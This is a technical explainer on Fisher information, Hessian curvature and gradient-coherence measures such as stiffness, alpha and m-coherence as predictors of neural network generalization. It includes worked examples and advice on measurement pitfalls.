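# Fisher information and gradient coherence as predictors of generalization

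## Training runs, gradients and generalization

Researchers have proposed Fisher information and gradient coherence as predictors of generalization, which is how well a neural network does on data outside its training set. Each is a family of quantities computed during training from gradients, which training also uses to adjust the network's parameters. Fisher information measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to those parameters. Gradient coherence measures the extent to which different training examples push them in the same direction.

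### Models, losses and gradients

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which take an input x, such as a photograph, and return a probability for each possible label y. This probability is usually written p(y|x; θ), where θ stands for all the model's parameters, often millions of them. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. With ten labels, assigning each the same probability gives a loss of 2.3. Accuracy counts only whether the top-ranked label is correct, so the loss can rise while accuracy stays the same if a model grows more confident in its existing mistakes.

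Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss on example i, written g_i, is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. These are the per-example gradients. Their average over the m training examples is g, and one step of gradient descent moves the parameters a short way against it:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t), where g(t) = (1/m) Σ g_i(t)

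η is the learning rate, or step size. Averaging over the whole training set at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD uses the gradient of a small subset of the data, the mini-batch, and one full pass through the data is an epoch (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). The sequence of values that θ takes during training is the training trajectory. Any gradient measure depends on the point on that trajectory and the set of examples used to compute it, so a reported value means little unless both are stated.

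### Curvature

The gradient is the slope of the loss, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. The higher the curvature at a minimum, the more a small change to the parameters raises the loss. For example, the one-parameter loss ½aθ² is a parabola with its minimum at zero and second derivative a. Moving θ 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if a = 1 and by 0.1 if a = 20.

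Curvature also limits the learning rate. With curvature a, the slope at θ is aθ, so one gradient step at learning rate η takes θ to (1 − ηa)θ. If ηa is below 2, the parameter converges to the minimum. If it is above 2, each step overshoots further than the one before. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, and the run converges. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the run diverges even though the shallow direction is still converging.

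A real network's second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian (H). Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of those curvatures. The curvatures can change greatly during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues trained one network with infinitesimally small steps and saw its largest eigenvalue rise from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. With ordinary step sizes and the full training set in every step, the largest eigenvalue typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, although the parabola suggests that training should diverge. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the eigenvalue rises only if the level at which it would settle is above its starting value and the effective learning rate leaves room for the rise.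 The learning rate therefore partly determines the measured curvature, which complicates comparisons between runs with different learning rates.

Many researchers expect flat solutions, those with low curvature, to generalize better. Wilson (2025) defends this connection in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that flatter solutions are easier to compress and tend to have wider decision boundaries. Wilson also grants that curvature depends on how the parameters are written, so it is easy to construct flatter solutions that generalize no better. Cohen and colleagues state that they do not claim any link between the largest eigenvalue they study and generalization.

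### Gradient noise

Training examples rarely have the same gradient at a given point. Suppose a model has one parameter and four training examples with gradients 3, 1, −1 and 1. The average is 1, so full-batch gradient descent would take the same step if all four gradients were 1. In that case the step would reduce the loss on every example equally, but with the original gradients it increases the loss on the third example.

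The disagreement between the gradients of individual examples is called gradient noise. It appears as randomness when training uses mini-batches, because the average gradient over a batch depends on which examples are in it. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) gives the variance of the batch gradient as inversely proportional to the batch size B. If the batch is drawn without replacement from a dataset of D examples, the variance scales as 1/B − 1/D, which is zero when the batch is the whole dataset. The disagreement between examples remains even then, because it depends on the data and the current parameters, not the batch size. Coherence measures express this disagreement as a ratio.

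### Held-out performance and the generalization gap

Held-out performance is loss or accuracy on data that played no part in training. The generalization gap is the difference between held-out performance and performance on the training data. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) give an example on CIFAR-10 in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They trained one widened version of VGG-11, an image classifier, in the normal way and another in a setting that forced it to behave as a linear approximation of itself.

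| Wide VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% | 10.2 points |
| Linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% | −0.7 points |

The linearized network has a much smaller generalization gap, but its held-out accuracy is 28 points lower. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives the more extreme example of a network that has taken no training steps, whose gap is zero. The philosophical study *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the general point that the gap doesn't show how high or low the training or test error is.

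Authors use "generalization" for both test performance and the gap between training and test performance. Chatterjee and Zielinski explicitly mean the gap, while Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, report their main results as final test accuracy. When every model under comparison reaches 100% training accuracy, as is common in image-classification experiments, the gap in accuracy equals the test error, so both measures rank the models the same way. The rankings can differ when some models are too small, or trained too briefly, to fit their training set.

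### The random-label puzzle

Much of the current interest in these measures goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in standard image datasets with a random one, which left nothing to learn, and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. The networks still fitted all or nearly all of the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. A small Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images and 9.78%, or chance level, on the test images. With the true labels and no explicit regularization (methods added to prevent overfitting), the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet,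 which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The same architecture, trained with the same optimizer, can memorize random labels and generalize from real ones. Older theories do not easily explain both results. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of functions a model can represent is limited. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of that limit, is based on how well the set can fit random labels. It is close to its maximum for these networks, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Uniform stability, a worst-case bound on how much replacing one training example can matter, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on real labels from training on random ones. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, these results do not contradict the classical theorems.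 The theorems' conditions do not hold here, which leaves the good performance unexplained.

Researchers disagree about how puzzling it is that networks able to fit random labels still generalize. Wilson argues that this behaviour is not specific to neural networks. A 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term can fit pure noise, yet it recovers simple structure in data that has it. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the noisy-label results on CIFAR-10. PAC-Bayes bounds on error are tighter for solutions that are more likely under a chosen prior, whatever the size of the set they come from, and they do distinguish real labels from random ones. One such bound caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied with appeals to simplicity, because they know of no theorem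 that ties the simplicity of an individual model to generalization. Wilson's bounds are theorems, but they are tight only if the prior favours the solutions that training finds, and Wilson says it is an open question why training larger networks should favour compressible solutions.

A measure that takes the same value on real and random labels cannot track generalization, and a plausible measure of simplicity may fail even when the labels are real. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear models to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that a preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so choosing the model with the smaller norm would have meant choosing the worse one.

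Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that the missing part of the explanation is how per-example gradients interact, and they illustrate this with a linear model that can be solved by hand. The model has six weights, starts from zero, and trains on four examples under squared loss. In the "random" dataset, each example has one informative feature, which no other example shares. In the "real" dataset, each example has the same private feature plus a sixth feature, common to all, that also predicts the label. One example contributes to each private entry of the average gradient, while all four contribute to the shared entry, so the shared weight grows four times as fast as each private weight. When training on the "real" data ends, the shared weight is 0.8 and each private weight is 0.2. Both runs fit their training examples perfectly, but they differ on a fifth, held-out example with the label −1.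 The model outputs −0.8 after training on the "real" data, but after training on the "random" data it outputs 0, the same as before training. Memorization here means fitting an example through features that help hardly any other examples, and it can be distinguished from generalization by looking at the gradients during training.

The linear-model example shows why someone might look for a predictor of generalization in the gradients of individual training examples. It proves nothing about deep networks, which are not linear models with hand-picked features.

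### Three prediction tasks

The claim that a measure "predicts generalization" can mean three different things. One is early ranking, which means using a measurement taken early in each of several runs with different settings to order the runs by their final result. Jastrzębski and colleagues do this with the trace of the Fisher matrix. They record it when the training loss first crosses a threshold, between 2 and 7 epochs in, and compare it with final test accuracy across learning rates.

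Gap tracking requires a measure to rise and fall with the generalization gap during a single training run, ideally closely enough to indicate when to stop. Stopping early can improve test accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without regularization, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% but ended at 59.80%. They saw no such benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10.

The remaining job is to forecast performance on a task or data distribution that differs from the training data. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), for example, tries to use the weights of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, to predict their scores in environments absent from their training. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A quantity that ranks learning rates correctly may be useless for choosing when to stop training, and one that does both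 may still fail to predict performance on unfamiliar data.

### Why not use a validation set?

The obvious alternative to gradient-based predictors is to measure performance directly on held-out labelled data. A validation set of 1,000 examples is enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point, and this requires no theory, so a gradient-based predictor has to provide some further benefit to be useful.

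Predicting generalization without a validation set may help when labels are scarce. Every example held back for validation is one fewer for training, and the held-back sample may itself be biased (*Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, 2026). The same paper mentions automated searches over architectures and settings, where a reliable early signal would avoid the compute needed to finish poor runs. Early validation accuracy is also available at that stage, so the predictor has to outperform it. The case for a predictor is probably strongest when the data shift, because a validation set drawn from the training distribution does not directly measure performance on other data. *GeNeX* (2026), which proposes a method against overfitting to the validation set, treats noisy, biased or unrepresentative validation signals as an ordinary problem in deployment.

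Some researchers are more interested in why networks generalize than in predicting how well they will. If penalizing a quantity during training improves held-out accuracy, that suggests something about why networks generalize and may lead to better training methods. A measure can be useful for these purposes even if a validation set would always predict generalization better.

### The kernel regime

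Much of the exact theory of how networks learn applies only in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, in which the parameters move so little that the network behaves almost as a linear model around its starting point. This linear model replaces the output f(x; θ) with f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the initial parameter vector. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that sufficiently wide networks stay close to this approximation throughout training if the learning rate is small enough, with exact agreement only at infinite width. A training example x′ then affects the prediction at x only through the inner product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). This is the neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, 2018) introduced and showed to stay constant in the infinite-width limit. Under squared loss, this gives closed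 formulas for held-out predictions. The drawback, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that nothing happening inside the network during training affects what it learns. The linearized VGG-11 in the table above was in this regime, and a linearized ResNet did even worse, with 56.7% held-out accuracy against 91.0% for the standard version, so results proved for the kernel regime need separate testing on ordinary networks. The regime looks most realistic for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from the original weights keeps fine-tuning close to linear, and that properties of the kernel measured beforehand then correlate strongly with the outcome, though it acknowledges that not all fine-tuning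 behaves this way.

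## Measuring Fisher information during training

The Fisher matrix, F, describes how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change. It combines those probabilities with the output gradients that make up the neural tangent kernel, but it applies to any network, inside or outside the kernel regime. F is defined without the true labels, so the many published "Fisher" measurements that use them are of a different quantity.

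### Two readings of F

Write g(x, y) for the gradient of the loss −log p(y|x; θ) on input x with label y. For m inputs, the Fisher matrix is

F = (1/m) Σ_i E[g(x_i, ŷ) g(x_i, ŷ)ᵀ], with ŷ drawn from p(y|x_i; θ)

The outer product ggᵀ is a square table whose entry in row j and column k is the jth entry of g times the kth. E is the average over possible labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The diagonal entries of F are therefore the mean squares of the gradient's entries, and their sum, the Fisher trace, is the gradient's mean squared length.

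F also measures the distance between nearby models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. Between the model at θ and the model at θ + d, it equals the average of log p(ŷ|x; θ) − log p(ŷ|x; θ + d) over labels drawn from the model at θ. Expanding this in powers of d gives a first-order term dᵀE[g]. That term is zero, because Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p, and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The second-order term is half of dᵀE[∇²(−log p)]d, where

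∇²(−log p) = −∇²p/p + (∇p/p)(∇p/p)ᵀ

Averaging over the model's labels removes −∇²p/p for the same reason as before. This leaves the average of ggᵀ, which is F, so the divergence is approximately ½dᵀFd. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) give the full derivation in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. The KL divergence is not symmetric in general, but Martens (2014) notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that its second-order term is the same in both directions.

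A logistic model with one parameter shows that the two readings agree. The probability of label 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the gradient of the log loss with respect to θ is (p − y)x. When x = 1 and p = 0.9, the gradient is −0.1 if the label is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0. The model assigns these labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the expected squared gradient is F = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Raising θ by 0.1 moves the prediction from 0.900 to 0.909. The exact KL divergence between the two models is 0.00044, close to the Fisher approximation of ½ × 0.09 × 0.1² = 0.00045.

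With more than two classes, the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters for input i, and π_i the vector of predicted probabilities. Then

F = (1/m) Σ_i J_iᵀ (diag(π_i) − π_i π_iᵀ) J_i

The matrix in the middle depends only on the probabilities, and its trace is 1 − Σπ². With ten classes, this is 0.9 for a uniform prediction and about 0.02 for one that puts 0.99 on a single class. The trace of F can therefore fall because the logits have become less sensitive to the parameters or because the model has become more confident, and it cannot distinguish these causes alone.

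### The measurement step by step

1. Fix the parameters at one point on the training trajectory and choose the inputs. Jastrzębski and colleagues used 2,500 images for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they related the early trace to final accuracy.
2. Run the network on each input and draw one label at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for that input and that drawn label, separately for every input. This takes one backward pass per input through the network.
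4. Square the entries of each gradient and average over the inputs. The averages estimate the diagonal of F, and their sum estimates the trace.

Drawing one label per input is enough for an unbiased estimate, but the estimate can be noisy. In the logistic example, a single draw gives 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.24 around a true value of 0.09. Averaging over inputs like this one reduces the standard error to about 24% of F with 128 inputs and about 5% with 2,500. Confident models are the hardest to measure because labels that the model rarely draws contribute most of the trace, as in this example, where the 10% of draws that give 0.81 account for 90% of F.

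Some implementations avoid this noise by always taking the most likely label, but this biases the estimate, as Kunstner and colleagues point out. In the logistic example the estimate would be 0.01 every time, and under squared loss it is always zero. Drawing many labels per input is also a poor remedy, since each draw repeats the derivatives of the logits, which take the most computation. It is better to compute those derivatives once and use the formula with J_i, which has no label-sampling noise. This exact calculation needs roughly one backward pass per class for each input, so 8,192 inputs with 100 classes take about 819,200 passes.

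### Cheaper forms of the matrix

The full Fisher information matrix F has d² entries for a model with d parameters. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment has about 1.6 million parameters, so its F has about 2.6 trillion entries. Researchers who need only the product of F and a particular vector can compute it without storing F, using one linearized forward pass and one backward pass. Otherwise, they store only part of F.

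The trace reduces F to a single number, while the diagonal keeps one number per parameter but drops all interactions between parameters. Per-layer blocks keep only the interactions within each layer. The trace of F is the sum of the traces of these blocks, so measuring them separately also shows how sensitivity is distributed across layers.

A block for a large layer is still too big to store. K-FAC, which Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates it with two much smaller matrices. For a layer that multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix, the weight gradient for one example is the outer product of a and b, where b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The exact block averages the Kronecker product of aaᵀ and bbᵀ, which contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and bbᵀ separately, then takes the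 Kronecker product of the averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC stores two million entries instead of a trillion.

The saving introduces an error that more data cannot remove, because aaᵀ and bbᵀ are usually correlated across examples. Suppose there are two equally common examples. In the first, a and b both have squared length 1, and in the second, both have squared length 3. The true trace of the block is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/2 = 5, but K-FAC multiplies the average squared lengths and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If the large a were paired with the small b and vice versa, the true trace would be 3 and K-FAC would still give 4. K-FAC was designed for optimization, where this error may matter little, but someone who wants only the trace has no reason to accept it.

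Random estimates reduce the computation without adding bias. For every input in a batch and every possible label, Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, multiplies log p(y|x) by a random sign and by √p(y|x), which the software treats as a constant. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the sum of these terms, v. In vvᵀ, the products of different terms have random signs and average to zero. Each term multiplied by itself contributes p(∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ, and these contributions add up to F times the number of inputs. The squared entries of v therefore estimate the diagonal of that sum, and the squared length of v estimates its trace.

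The standard deviation of one such estimate of a diagonal entry is at most √2 times the true value. It falls roughly with the square root of the number of batches, to about 12.5% of the true value after 128 batches that contribute equally. Sun tested the method on six combinations of model and task, covering text, images and speech, with 128 batches of 64 inputs each. The average relative error of a diagonal entry was between 0.11 and 0.22. Using the true labels instead took about the same time and gave errors between 0.17 and 56.8. Both ranges are relative to the exact diagonal on the same 8,192 inputs, so they leave out any error from using a subset of the data.

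Sun also argues that the ordinary estimate from sampled labels can be arbitrarily bad, and gives the example of a single neuron whose inputs occasionally take extreme values. The error in that example comes from sampling the inputs at random. The new estimator avoids this error because it uses the whole dataset, but it would have the same problem on a random subset.

| Form | Numbers stored | Backward passes | Error |
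|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | d² | One per input | Sampling noise |
| Trace | 1 | One per input | Sampling noise |
| Diagonal | d | One per input | Sampling noise; no interactions between parameters |
| Per-layer blocks | Sum of squared layer sizes | One per input | Sampling noise; no interactions between layers |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One per batch | As for blocks, plus a bias if aaᵀ and bbᵀ are correlated |
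| Sun's estimate of the trace or diagonal | 1 or d | One per batch | Unbiased; standard deviation of a diagonal entry at most √2 times its value for one estimate |

### F, C and H side by side

Replacing the model's labels with the true ones turns F into the gradient second-moment matrix, C. The Hessian, H, also uses the true labels, but it averages second derivatives of the loss instead of products of first derivatives. Subtracting the outer product of the mean gradient from C gives the gradient covariance, S. The logistic example, with x = 1 and p = 0.9, shows how the four matrices differ. Suppose the data contain this input many times, and some share of its true labels differ from the model's prediction of 1.

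| Labels that disagree | F | H | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

F and H do not change with the labels here, while C changes by a factor of 17. C matches F only if the model is wrong exactly as often as its probabilities imply. C is smaller than F when the model is underconfident and larger when the model is overconfident.

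Machine-learning papers often call C the "empirical Fisher", which is misleading because more data does not necessarily make C a better estimate of F. C uses labels from the data, while F uses labels drawn from the model's predictive distribution. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, show the difference by estimating a mean under squared loss. F and H equal 1 whatever the data, while C at the solution equals the variance of the data, even with infinitely many samples. Statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for F itself when it is computed on a sample of inputs, and some machine-learning papers call C simply "the Fisher". To tell which matrix a paper measured, a reader has to check where the labels came from.

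Kunstner and colleagues examine the usual defence of C, that it approaches F once the model fits the data well. For C to approach F, the model must be able to represent the true label probabilities and have enough data to find them. They fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 points from two overlapping clouds. When the clouds had different shapes, which breaks an assumption of the model, C was a poor approximation of the curvature even at the minimum. These models were at least 85% accurate, against 73% for the correctly specified model, so high accuracy does not show that C is close to F.

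Large networks also fail the condition because they can fit every training label. As they do, each per-example gradient shrinks towards zero, and so does C. F does not shrink under squared loss, and under cross-entropy it shrinks more slowly than C. For example, if the logistic model assigns probability 0.99 to each correct label, F is 0.0099 and C is 0.0001. When C is plotted as "Fisher information", a collapse late in training can therefore mostly reflect the falling training loss.

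The harm from substituting C for F is easiest to see in optimization. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F, so that each step accounts for how much it changes the predictions. Martens gives a one-parameter example with loss ½θ², for which F = 1 and C = θ². Dividing the gradient θ by F gives steps that shrink as θ approaches the minimum at zero. Dividing it by C gives 1/θ, so the steps grow as θ approaches zero. At θ = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the update with F moves θ to 0.09, and the update with C moves it to −0.9. Kunstner and colleagues found that, on a linear regression for Boston house prices, updates based on C pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient at some points. C worked well on one of their classification datasets, so the substitution is unreliable but not always harmful.

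C is still useful. It contains the gradient noise that F leaves out, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that optimizers based on C may succeed because they adapt to that noise. The Takeuchi information criterion, which estimates the generalization gap, requires both C and H. C also takes less computation during training, which already computes gradients with the true labels, while F needs an extra backward pass.

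### How the matrices compare during training

Thomas and colleagues measured all three matrices exactly in small networks. They shrank the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels so the full matrices would fit in memory. They trained five architectures, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, with several learning rates, batch sizes and dataset sizes. They compared the matrices' scale by the ratio of their traces, and their direction by the cosine between them, which is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

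At the start of training, H was not aligned with F or C. All three later became closely aligned, with cosines far above those of random low-rank matrices. F and H also had nearly the same scale, but C was larger. In a trained network, a measure that depends only on the matrix's direction might therefore still be accurate when computed from C instead of F, but one that depends on its size, such as the trace, would not.

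A low training loss did not guarantee that F and C were close. A few confident mistakes can explain this. Suppose a logistic model with x = 1 assigns a probability of 0.0001 to a label that occurs 1% of the time. The average loss is only 0.09, but C is about 0.01 and F about 0.0001, a hundredfold difference.

These results provide little evidence about the first few epochs, when Jastrzębski and colleagues record the trace, because Thomas and colleagues measured only every 75,000 steps. That is once every 96 epochs with their smallest batches and largest training sets, and even less often with other settings. Jastrzębski and colleagues offer some evidence from larger networks, including a DenseNet and a 56-layer ResNet, in which the traces of F and H were strongly correlated during training.

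### Why the traces of F and H agree in ReLU networks

For many classifiers, the agreement between the traces of F and H is exact and follows from the architecture. Under softmax cross-entropy the Hessian is

H = F + (1/m) Σ_i Σ_k r_ik ∇²z_k(x_i)

where z_k is the logit for class k and r_ik is the predicted probability of class k minus 1 if k is the true label, or minus 0 if it is not. F and H can differ only where the logits have non-zero second derivatives.

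A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight lines. With all other layers fixed, each logit of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of one layer's weights. The logit's second derivatives with respect to any two weights in that layer are zero, except at the kinks between the pieces, where they do not exist. The within-layer blocks of F and H are therefore identical. The traces are equal too, because all the diagonal entries lie inside these blocks.

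The Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H differ in the entries that pair weights from different layers, because those weights multiply each other. For example, a network with one unit per layer and logit z = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) gives p = 0.9 when x = 1 and both weights are 1.48. Every entry of F is then 0.198. The diagonal entries of H are also 0.198, but its off-diagonal entries are 0.198 + (p − y), which is 0.098 if the true label is 1 and 1.098 if it is 0. Both matrices have a trace of 0.396. The largest eigenvalue of F is 0.396, but that of H is 0.296 for label 1 and 1.296 for label 0. A result about the trace of H therefore carries over to F in these networks, but a result about its largest eigenvalue, such as the finding that it hovers near 2/η, does not. Martens states that the whole Hessian coincides with the Fisher-type matrix for ReLU networks, which overlooks these terms between layers.

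The equality fails for networks with smooth activation functions and for layers whose own weights multiply each other, such as a transformer's attention layers if the query and key weights count as one layer. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, also adds a constant to the diagonal of H but doesn't change F. When the equality holds, the trace is usually easier to compute from F. Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated the trace of H by averaging zᵀHz over 30 random vectors z, which required a separate Hessian-vector product for each one.

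### Errors that spoil a measurement

The most common mistake is using the true labels to estimate F. It can be hard to notice because the code still runs and returns plausible positive numbers. In the logistic example with no disagreeing labels, this mistake gives 0.01 instead of 0.09. A simple check is to shuffle the true labels while keeping the parameters and inputs fixed. This should change an estimate of F only by sampling noise, but it will usually change C a great deal.

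Another error is to square the length of the batch-averaged gradient, which standard software returns, instead of averaging the squared lengths of the individual gradients. With model-sampled labels, the individual gradients are independent and have mean zero, so the squared length of their average over B examples has an expected value of the trace divided by B. Two runs with batch sizes of 128 and 512 would appear to differ fourfold even if their Fisher traces were equal. Multiplying the squared length by B gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the trace from one backward pass. No such correction exists for true labels, because the result mixes the squared length of the expected gradient with the noise.

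Jastrzębski and colleagues chose the squared batch average as a penalty during training because it takes little compute. In a small convolutional network, it correlated very well with the true trace until the final phase of training. When reporting the trace, they computed it from individual gradients, except in their comparison with H, where they used the mini-batch version, which was smaller than H, as expected.

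Batch normalization layers rescale each activation by its mean and variance over the batch. The loss on one example then depends on the other examples, so a per-example gradient has no clear meaning. Jastrzębski and colleagues solve this by putting these layers in evaluation mode, which uses stored averages. The trace still explodes at initialization in such networks, so for their penalty experiments they looked for its maximum only after the first epoch, since otherwise the starting point could have been the maximum in every run.

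F also depends on whether the inputs come from the training set or a held-out set, and on whether they are randomly cropped or flipped. Some papers, including Kunstner et al. and Sun, define F as a sum over examples instead of an average, which multiplies it by 50,000 on the CIFAR-10 training set. The trace depends on how the network is parameterized, so two networks that compute the same function can have different traces. A usable report states at least the inputs and their number, the source of the labels, the point in training, the mode of any normalization layers, and whether F is a sum or an average.

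### Monitoring tools

Cockpit, a monitoring tool for PyTorch introduced in *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021), displays the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, a diagonal version of the Takeuchi criterion, and the length of the batch gradient while a network trains. Each of its three standard configurations less than doubles the training time. Cockpit has no built-in Fisher trace, but in a ReLU classifier that meets the conditions above, its Hessian trace equals the Fisher trace on the current mini-batch. The gradient length is not a substitute for the Fisher trace because it uses true labels and averages the gradients before squaring. Cockpit also tracks how widely the individual gradients scatter around their mean, both parallel and perpendicular to it.

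## Measuring the coherence of gradients

Measures of gradient coherence are based on the fact that a small training step on one example changes the loss on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. They differ in how they average these inner products and what they divide by, so the same gradients can look coherent on one measure and incoherent on another.

### How a step on one example affects another

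Suppose the parameters move a short way against the gradient of example i, from θ to θ − ηg_i. A Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss on example j:

L_j(θ − ηg_i) − L_j(θ) ≈ −η g_i·g_j

If the inner product g_i·g_j is positive, a gradient step on example i lowers the loss on example j. If it is negative, the step raises that loss, and if it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on it. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) calls this tendency of two losses to move together "stiffness".

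The approximation leaves out terms in η², which can matter at ordinary step sizes. For a full-batch step, the largest omitted term is ½η²gᵀHg. When the largest curvature is near 2/η, as it often is in full-batch training, and the gradient lies along that direction, this term roughly cancels the first-order decrease. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales the update to each parameter, and Chatterjee and Zielinski note that a coherence analysis would have to account for such a transformation.

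### Measures built from pairs

The simplest summary is the mean inner product over all pairs of per-example gradients, including each gradient paired with itself. This equals |g|², the squared length of the mean gradient. It has no natural scale, because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies |g|² by 100.

Fort and colleagues remove the gradients' scale in two ways. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the inner product, counting +1 for a pair of gradients that agrees and −1 for a pair that conflicts. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. Both averages exclude pairings of a gradient with itself, which always give 1.

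Fort and colleagues also average separately for each pair of classes. An overall average mostly reflects pairs of examples from different classes, because with ten classes of equal size, only about a tenth of pairs share a class. The two examples in a pair can both come from the training set, both from the validation set, or one from each. Mixed pairs are the most relevant to generalization because they show whether a training step helps an unseen example, but they require labelled held-out data. In these experiments, all three kinds of pair gave very similar results.

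Gradient confusion depends on the least aligned pair of gradients. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) defines a bound ζ ≥ 0 such that no inner product between two gradients is below −ζ, and uses it to study how fast SGD converges. In experiments, researchers usually report the minimum cosine similarity. A single conflicting pair can determine this minimum, and adding examples can lower it but never raise it.

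### Alpha and m-coherence

Alpha compares two decreases in the loss. When all examples share the step −ηg, the average loss falls by about η|g|². If each example could take its own step −ηg_i from the same starting point, the average fall would be η times the mean of |g_i|². Alpha is the ratio of the two:

α = |g|² / mean(|g_i|²) = |g|² / tr(C)

Here tr(C) is the trace of the gradient second-moment matrix. Alpha is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they average to zero. Rescaling the loss does not change alpha.

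If m gradients are all orthogonal, alpha is 1/m whatever their lengths. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore multiply alpha by m to get m-coherence, which is 1 for orthogonal gradients and m for identical ones. They interpret it as the number of examples that one example's step helps, itself included. The count includes partial help and subtracts harm, so an m-coherence of 41 could mean that a step fully helps 40 other examples or helps 4,000 others by 1% each.

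### The four-example dataset

The linear model with four training examples shows the calculation in full. In the "real" dataset, where each example has one private feature and one shared by all, the signs of the features and labels cancel, which leaves these gradients:

g₁ = −r(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

g₂ = −r(0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1)

g₃ = −r(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1)

g₄ = −r(0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

The number r is the size of the prediction error, which by symmetry is the same for all four examples throughout training. Each gradient has squared length 2r². The mean gradient is −r(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1), with squared length r²(4 × 1/16 + 1) = 1.25r². Alpha is therefore 1.25/2 = 5/8, and m-coherence is 4 × 5/8 = 2.5.

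The inner products give the same answer. A step on one example changes that example's loss in proportion to 2r² and the loss on each of the other three in proportion to r², half as much. Relative to the change in the example's own loss, the total is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5.

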